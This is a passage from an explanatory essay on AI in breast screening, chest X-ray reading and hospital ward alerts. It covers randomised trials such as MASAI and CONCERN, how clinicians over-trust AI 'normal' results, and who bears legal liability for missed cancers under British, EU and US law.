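The reader experiments measured how a wrong "normal" from the AI affects a single decision. Patients' overall outcomes also depend on how many extra tumours the AI helps doctors find. Randomised trials can measure both effects together, and the best evidence comes from breast screening.

### The Swedish screening trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. With AI, a program called Transpara first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read it if the score was 10, which happened for 7.2% of the women, and one read it otherwise.

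Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group without AI (5.0 per 1,000). The two groups had nearly the same number of false alarms (772 and 765), although radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

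The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of that range is just inside the limit.

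Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The trial calculated it as follows:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates work out to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that would probably have gone undetected for at least two more years. Finding these early may spare a woman harsher treatment later, or it may mean treating a cancer that would never have harmed her. Hernström and colleagues point out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that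 detection of the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer did not increase.

One or two radiologists with AI did at least as well as two without it. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system. Detection was also higher with AI in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without in a German study of 463,094 women, and a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme.

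### Cancers that the AI scored as low risk

Scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk in the trial. The table shows, by risk level, the cancers that radiologists found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It excludes 306 women whom the software failed to score.

| AI score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
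| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

In the low-risk group, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer. Radiologists called back 259 of these women for tests, some because they had reported symptoms. Six of the 259 had cancer.

The table leaves out low-scoring cancers that the lone radiologist missed, which would be among the interval cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is still working out which cancers the screening missed and whether they were visible.

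*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some idea of what to expect. It applied an AI score from 1 to 10 to past mammograms that two radiologists had read without it. Of 305 interval cancers, 60% scored below 10, so only one radiologist would have read those mammograms under the Swedish rules. Losing the second reader would have made little difference to these women, since both readers had missed the cancer. The 7.3% of 949 screen-detected cancers that also scored below 10, about 69 women, are more worrying because the Swedish rules would have removed one of the two radiologists who might have spotted the tumour.

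The lone radiologist also knew that the score was low. The designers intended this because they expected radiologists to call back fewer healthy women when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. They accepted that this prevalence effect might also make a radiologist less inclined to act on a faint tumour in a low-scoring image.

Lång's team plans to run the AI on the control group's mammograms. They could then compare women with low scores in both groups to see whether they fared worse with one reader who had the AI's results than with two who didn't. One reassuring sign so far is that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see.

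### A higher total can include new misses

A trial like MASAI compares the total number of cancers found in two groups of women. Setting chance aside, its 76 extra cancers could mean that AI helped 76 women and harmed none, or that it helped 120 and led radiologists to miss cancers in 44 others. Researchers have to read the same mammograms with and without AI to tell which happened.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues did so in Córdoba, Spain, for *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Two radiologists read the images of 31,301 women without AI. In a parallel reading, Transpara classified every image with a score of 1 to 7 as normal, with no radiologist looking at it, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. OncoDaily's summary of the trial gives the results:

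| | Found by standard reading | Missed by standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the AI strategy | 174 | 54 |
| Missed by the AI strategy | 24 | Unknown |

In the trial, the AI strategy found 228 cancers, 15% more than the 198 found by standard reading. It found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. If the hospital had used only the AI strategy, the women with those 24 cancers would have received a normal result, even though the programme would have found more cancers overall.

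The AI had scored 11 of the 24 lost cancers as low risk, so no radiologist saw them. The other 13 presumably went to two radiologists with AI support, who let them pass. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that images the breast in thin layers, though fewer than half of all the women had it. Cancer detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis and rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary mammograms.

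A woman who doesn't know whether she has a tumour, or what kind, would still have a better chance of an early diagnosis with the AI strategy. The strategy also cut radiologists' readings by 63.6%. But more women were called back for tests (5.5% instead of 4.8%), a larger increase than the researchers had set as acceptable.

### General radiologists with a specialist check

General radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms in the United States. In July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a study of whether AI could bring their results closer to those of breast specialists. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). Axente works for DeepHealth, which makes the software and employs the study's lead author, Matthew McCabe.

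*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a system in which software marked suspicious areas while the radiologist was reading. If the radiologist decided not to call back a woman whose images the software rated as suspicious, a breast specialist could review the case. With this system, general radiologists' detection rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Specialists using it found 4.76 per 1,000, and their detection did not change significantly.

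General radiologists also called back more women, 10.4%, up from 9.06%. By these figures, there were about ten extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The study compared results before and after the system came into use, so other changes over that time may have contributed.

The American study and the British eye-tracking experiment measured different things, though Pesapane describes their results as pointing in opposite directions. The American result is an average over all cancers, while the harm found in the British experiment covers only cancers that the AI missed. The specialist check in the American system catches a radiologist's miss only if the AI flagged the image, so it does nothing for a woman whose tumour the AI overlooked. McCabe and colleagues had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count those women.

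### A ward score based on nurses' concern

Alerts for ward patients have had mixed results in randomised trials. The most favourable result comes from CONCERN, which estimates a patient's risk from the way nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often than the rules require and to add comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that doctors rarely read these entries. CONCERN checks for these patterns every hour and displays a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, where the whole team can see it.

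*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a trial in which 37 of 74 units in four US hospitals were randomly chosen to show the system's icon. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 stays without it (0.95%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the icon.

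The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so the result doesn't mean that 35.6% fewer patients died in hospital. A death did not count if the patient had already developed sepsis or gone unexpectedly to intensive care. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were more common with the icon (505 against 377), so the count may have missed some deaths after those transfers.

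A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. At the rates of the units without the icon, the units with it would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so a gap in deaths would remain even if all 58 extra patients had died. The raw comparison is not quite fair, though, because 12 of the units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with nine of those with it. The adjusted figure accounts for this.

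The exclusions could also have biased the result. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any serious event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the icon group. A count of every death in both groups, including deaths after such an order, would be more convincing.

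Unlike a score meant to detect what staff have missed, CONCERN passes a nurse's worry on to doctors and other colleagues who may not know about it or share it. The original Epic sepsis model also depended on what staff had already done, but it drew on doctors' orders, so its alerts often repeated what doctors already suspected.

CONCERN offers little protection when no nurse is worried. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the "CONCERN Early Warning System would not work without" nurses' expert judgement. If a patient is quietly getting worse and the nurse hasn't noticed, the record contains no extra checks and the icon may stay green. The same could happen on a short-staffed ward where a worried nurse has no time for extra checks. If nurses came to trust the green icon and checked those patients less, they would record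 less of the information that could turn it red.

An earlier trial of a more conventional alert found only a modest benefit. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) covered 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. An algorithm's alerts either went to the rapid response team or stayed hidden. When the team received the alerts, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when it didn't. With so few patients, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction. Hospital stays were shorter with the alerts, averaging about 8.4 days instead of 9.4. The favourable TREWS results did not come from a randomised trial. LungIMPACT, which was randomised, found that faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster diagnosis.

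### Tests of the proposed safeguards

Pesapane tells trainee radiologists to form their own opinion before they look at the AI's output. The MASAI trial's procedure partly matched this advice. Its radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, but were told to switch on its marks only at the end of the reading. Since the trial had no group that saw the marks immediately, it can't show how much the delay helped. Radiologists who read first can also still drop a correct suspicion after seeing the AI's result, as those in the Swedish reader experiment often did.

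In a stricter version, the radiologists don't see the AI's result, which can only add cases for discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which a mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had called it normal. This limits the harm of an AI miss better than the other arrangements tested in breast screening, because the woman still gets the ordinary double reading from radiologists who don't know that the AI found nothing.

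Adding AI support to routine reading can also help doctors find more cancers. In the Scottish screening study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, doctors diagnosed 106 cancers through routine reading of 10,889 women's mammograms and another 11 with the AI's support. This approach takes more time because it requires extra discussions.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). They asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. With an ordinary model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With a deliberately biased model,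 it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations even showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

For a missed tumour, explanations may help even less, because the AI has made no mark to explain.

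Showing the AI's confidence seems more promising, because doctors would see scores just below the threshold. MASAI showed a score for every image and had good overall results, though it did not separately test the effect of displaying scores. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, however, uncertain probabilities made radiologists less accurate. A score can also mislead readers who take it for a probability. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

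Lowering the threshold has a more predictable effect. If two radiologists had also read the MASAI mammograms with scores of 8 and 9, this would have added 6,351 readings among the first 39,996 women in the AI group and cut the saving in work from 44% to about 37%. Of the 36 cancers that a lone radiologist found, 30 had these scores, so a second reader would probably be most useful for these mammograms. But because the lone radiologist had already found those 30, the benefit would come from similar cancers that the radiologist missed, and their number is unknown. A second reader would probably also raise more false alarms.

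There is less evidence that training helps. In Kunar and Watson's experiment, warnings about the software's errors made volunteers rely on it less, but the volunteers were not radiologists. In MASAI, the AI group's detection rate was 20% higher after the first 80,000 women and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software better, partly from hearing what happened to the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the change. This kind of feedback is mainly about women who were recalled, so radiologists may not hear about a missed cancer until a year or more later, if at all.

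Another option is to give each case entirely to the AI or to radiologists, so that the AI's answer can't sway a human reader. Agarwal and colleagues favour this approach unless radiologists can learn to properly combine the AI's estimates with their own. The Spanish trial left images with low scores to the AI, and the 19,917 images that no radiologist read included 11 known cancers.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a version in which the AI decides alone only when its confidence is high. According to Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, this reduced radiologists' work by 38% without changing detection or recalls. The radiologists also made more mistakes on the images for which the AI's confidence was low, and these images remain hard to read even when radiologists have more time for them.

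If no one reads the images the AI calls normal, the hospital needs another way to notice missed cancers. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. The obvious method is to re-read a random sample, but a small sample reveals little about missed cancers. In the Spanish trial, about one unread image in 1,800 contained a cancer that standard reading could find. Even if auditors caught everything standard reading would, an audit of 1,000 such images would find no cancers 58% of the time, and would still find none 33% of the time if the AI's miss rate doubled. The audit would take a radiologist 20 hours at 50 images an hour.

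Matching every "normal" result to later cancer diagnoses requires much less reading and reveals tumours that an auditor would miss. MASAI did this through Sweden's cancer registry. The drawback is delay, since the researchers had to follow the women for two years before they could count the interval cancers.

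## Who is held responsible when the AI and the doctor both miss it

A patient whose tumour was missed cannot sue the software, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed this, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. Any claim would have to be against the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the tool.

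A doctor who accepts a wrong AI result may face the argument that a careful doctor would have checked it. If the doctor instead rejects a correct result, the software's warning may be used in court to show that the disease could have been found. The Medical Protection Society fears that doctors will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors in products they don't control.

### Experiments with mock jurors

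In November 2026, Bettelheim reported for Axios on experiments that measured the second risk (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The main figures come from a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what the jurors heard about AI. The table shows how many jurors sided with the patient, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

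| What the jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% | 64–65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64–65% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had correctly flagged an abnormality and the radiologist overruled it. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they blamed the radiologist about as often as when they heard nothing about AI, so the AI's miss did little by itself to protect the radiologist from blame.

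The AI's miss became a better defence once jurors knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong (100% minus the negative predictive value). Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that the error rate corrects this assumption. Jurors may also have reasoned that if the AI is seldom wrong, a case it missed must have been hard. But the false omission rate is low for almost any tool when the disease is rare, so it could make a radiologist's reliance on a poor tool look reasonable.

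These verdicts give radiologists a reason to act on the AI's flags, but no extra reason to question a scan it calls normal. Bernstein told Axios he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves. Most of the AI marks that experts reviewed in LungIMPACT were false alarms, so many of those scans would be unnecessary.

A later experiment by the same team suggests how radiologists could reduce their legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI correctly flags a brain bleed, the radiologist disagrees, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers brain damage. Some jurors heard that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view. Others heard that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice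 and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two. The jurors gave the radiologist credit for the more careful procedure, even though it neither found the bleed nor spared the patient any harm.

The percentages are a poor forecast of actual verdicts, because real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with each other before they decide. Many countries also have no jury, and German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether doctors judge such cases differently from the public. It repeated a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the scenario, an AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy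 for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 1,202 US adults rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall, giving ratings of 6.03 and 5.31, but the gap was almost the same. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, both groups rated the doctor similarly for accepting and rejecting it. The doctor who followed both the AI and normal practice was among the best rated, even though the patient had been harmed. A radiologist who agrees when an AI wrongly labels a scan normal is in a somewhat similar position, though choosing a dose is a different kind of decision from reading a scan.

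### Blame for the hospital

Patients may blame the hospital as well as the doctor. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, with a case in which a patient was harmed. Participants rated the hospital's responsibility and how likely they would be to take legal action. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains that the versions of the case differed in how the doctor and the AI had worked together.

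| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviewed its output | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Doctor made an independent assessment and used the AI's input | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor review the AI's output barely reduced the blame, and the difference from AI alone could be due to chance. Blame only fell to about the level for a doctor working alone when the doctor also made an independent assessment. Many hospitals, including the one in the Medical Protection Society's X-ray case, use the arrangement in the third row.

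### British law

To win a negligence claim in Britain, a patient must show that the care fell below an acceptable standard and that this caused harm. English courts apply the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the same conduct. Since the Bolitho case in 1997, a judge can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis.

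No court has yet clarified how these tests apply to care that involves AI, according to guidance that NHS Resolution updated in September 2026. NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether staff used it as approved, and whether they ignored its known limitations. For example, qXR is known to perform poorly at the hilum, so a radiologist who was reassured when it marked nothing there might have to explain why.

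The guidance also says patients are far more likely to bring a claim against the NHS organisation than against the developer. NHS Resolution's schemes cover such claims, so a hospital doctor employed by the NHS would not normally pay the damages. The doctor can still face the stress of a claim and professional discipline, and the schemes don't pay for a defence against criminal charges of gross negligence.

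Patients may also be able to sue the manufacturer under product liability law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless, a rule known as strict liability. But Parliament wrote the Act for physical goods. The Medical Protection Society argues that it doesn't cover stand-alone software, whereas NHS Resolution says that the manufacturer of a faulty AI system "may be liable" under product liability law. NHS Resolution adds that this law may not cover harm that takes years to appear, as a missed cancer can, and therefore advises hospitals to write into their contracts how they will recover money from the manufacturer.

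A patient diagnosed late could be left without a claim for either negligence or a defective product. Suppose a tumour is so faint that most radiologists would miss it. The radiologist who missed it probably wasn't negligent under Bolam, and even if the software counts as a product, one miss hardly shows that it was defective. Many of the cases that AI and doctors both miss are likely to be like this, because the two tend to fail on the same hard images.

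The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the government set up to advise on future rules, published its recommendations on 10 September. Its members had agreed at an early meeting that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI, according to its minutes. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's view that clinicians should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on changing product liability law. The UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations in October, but this does not change the 1987 Act. Any change is more likely to come from the Law Commission, which is reviewing product liability and planned to consult on proposals in the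 second half of 2026.

### EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already expressly counts software as a product, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the Medical Protection Society, which wants Britain to follow the EU's example, a developer can be liable for a harmful update released after the sale and cannot use a contract to escape liability. It adds that a court may presume a defect or its link to the harm if that is at least probable and the case is so technical that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving it.

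The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, so software that hospitals already use may remain under the old ones. The Society expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, because of the post-Brexit agreements. In Belfast, but not in Liverpool, the family of a man with a missed tumour might then have a claim against the developer.

The presumption would help a patient who can't examine how the software works, but not every miss would count as a defect. A patient would have a better case if the tool missed far more tumours than its maker had promised, or if the maker knew that it performed poorly at the hilum and didn't warn hospitals.

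The EU's AI Act deals with prevention. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. For AI in medical devices, the Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027. An amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves this to 2 August 2028. Hospitals are already using X-ray software without the article's protection.

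Being aware of automation bias is also a modest requirement, and nobody has shown that it helps a radiologist find a tumour the AI has missed.

### US law

In the United States, malpractice law varies by state and juries decide many cases. Experts told Axios that there are few precedents on AI. In one, from Alabama, a family sued after a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The EU directive bans contract terms that limit a developer's liability, though a developer could still argue that the doctor caused the harm.

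Federal law exempts software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in its 2026 guidance on decision-support software. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

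Chest X-ray AI fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it counts as a device. The fourth condition matters more for ward scores. A doctor can easily review how NEWS is calculated, but not the Epic Deterioration Index, whose formula was still private in 2021. Even a fully transparent score gives the doctor little to review when it stays low, because no recommendation appears. The conditions determine only whether the software needs the FDA's oversight, not who pays if a patient is harmed.

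### The case for sharing liability with developers

The Medical Protection Society wants British law to treat AI systems as products under strict liability. It argues that responsibility should lie with whoever can control the risk, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and that this would give developers more reason to test their tools and make them safer.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, made similar demands in November 2026. It wants laws that protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry enough insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. A hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular tool would be responsible for the resulting errors.

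A radiologist reading chest X-rays with AI can't lower a threshold that the manufacturer has fixed, or see the scores just below it. The hospital chooses the product, and the devices compared in Sheffield differed widely in how many tumours they marked. Experts told Axios that software used on the wards may misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing.

Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, since the AMA represents doctors and the Society defends them against claims. Their proposals could also lead the AI to flag more cases, because a developer that pays for missed tumours but not for false alarms has a reason to lower its threshold. Doctors would then have many more flags to overrule, and mock jurors are hardest on doctors who overrule a flag that turns out to be right. The AMA's shield might not protect doctors in these cases, because it covers harm caused by the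 product, and here the product was correct.

### The case for leaving the final responsibility with the doctor

The traditional view is that AI is a tool, like a blood test, and that the doctor who uses it is responsible for the decision. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts take this view of systems whose output a doctor confirms or rejects. Holding the doctor responsible gives the patient a claim against one identifiable person who owed them a duty of care. A patient who sues a developer may need experts to examine the software, whereas a claim against a doctor over a missed tumour can start with the X-ray and another radiologist's opinion.

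Patients also want a doctor involved. In a US survey described in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?*, people were far more comfortable with medical AI when a clinician oversaw it. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* cites research by the Health Foundation, a British charity, in which the public asked for "meaningful human oversight". And doctors do catch errors, including 22 of the 55 cancers that the AI missed in LungIMPACT.

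Supporters fear that doctors will check less carefully if they know someone else shares the blame. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 Chinese doctors to four groups and analysed the results of 96. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change the diagnosis. One group read that they bore full responsibility, another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers, and a third received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

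| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7% |

Doctors who shared responsibility equally did about ten points worse than those with full responsibility, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 20. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. This suggests that dividing liability evenly could make doctors less accurate, but the cases were exam questions and a message on a screen told the doctors how much responsibility they had. A real law would also give developers a reason to improve the AI, whereas the experiment kept the AI the same.

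Doctors given full responsibility didn't do better than the control group either. The control doctors may have assumed they were fully responsible anyway, as they would be at work. With 24 doctors per group, the true effect could range from nine points worse to ten points better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more responsibility makes doctors more accurate.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

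Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm used by a public body, such as a risk score for defendants in court. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, because they defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. The policies then make a flawed tool look safe enough to use, and when it fails, its maker and the agency that bought it can blame the person overseeing it.

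Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a say before putting the algorithm into use. Before relying on its own radiologists to catch the AI's misses, a hospital that followed this approach would measure how many they catch.

Green wrote about government decisions, and his argument is weaker in medicine. A judge who sees a risk score may not learn for years whether the defendant would have reoffended, and often never does. A radiologist sees the same image as the AI, and later scans can show which reading was right. Some oversight in medicine has been shown to work, but that doesn't refute Green's main point. In LungIMPACT, the reporters also marked as normal most of the cancers that the AI missed, and hospitals were using the software before anyone had counted these misses.

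### Whether liability can make a doctor see more

Liability is supposed to prevent harm by making carelessness costly. Whether it can prevent a missed tumour depends on why the doctor missed it. A simple model treats the decision to order a CT scan as a comparison of costs:

order a scan if: chance of a tumour × cost of missing it > cost of the scan

A missed tumour can harm the patient and puts the doctor at risk of a lawsuit. The radiologist in the earlier example ordered a scan whenever the chance of a tumour was above 20%, which means treating a miss as five times as bad as a scan. After seeing the AI's "normal", the radiologist put the chance at 19% and sent the patient home. If fear of a lawsuit made a miss seem twice as bad, the cut-off would fall to 10% and the patient would get a scan. Liability can therefore help when a doctor has noticed something and is inclined to dismiss it,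 as Dr A did.

It can't do the same for a tumour that leaves no visible trace. In the example of 10,000 X-rays, the AI marked 7,958 patients' X-rays normal, and six of those patients, or about one in 1,326, had a tumour. A CT scan would be worthwhile only if a miss cost at least 1,326 times as much as a scan, which is about 265 times the radiologist's original ratio. The radiologist would then have to order scans for all 7,958 patients to find the six tumours.

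Between these extremes are tumours that a doctor could find by searching harder. The threat of a claim might encourage a longer search, but a claim for a missed cancer can arrive years after the reading, and the doctor may never hear about most misses. In the Rhode Island experiment with invented AI results, radiologists missed no fewer of the cancers that the AI marked as normal when its output was kept on the patient's file, where a lawyer could later find it.

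The reminders in Liu and Wu's experiment helped, but they appeared only when the doctor and the AI gave different diagnoses. A similar system in radiology would not prompt a second look at a cancer that the AI and the radiologist had both missed. On a ward, a nurse who has received no alert has no AI assessment to disagree with, and a court could judge only whether staff had carried out the checks they owed the patient with or without an alert.

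Hospitals and developers can do more about these cases than the doctor on duty, because they can compare thousands of results with later diagnoses and then change the threshold or the product. Liability might push them to do so. It could also push hospitals to have radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's result, since mock jurors were more forgiving of that procedure. That would prevent a wrong "normal" from influencing the first reading, but it would take up some of the time the software was bought to save.
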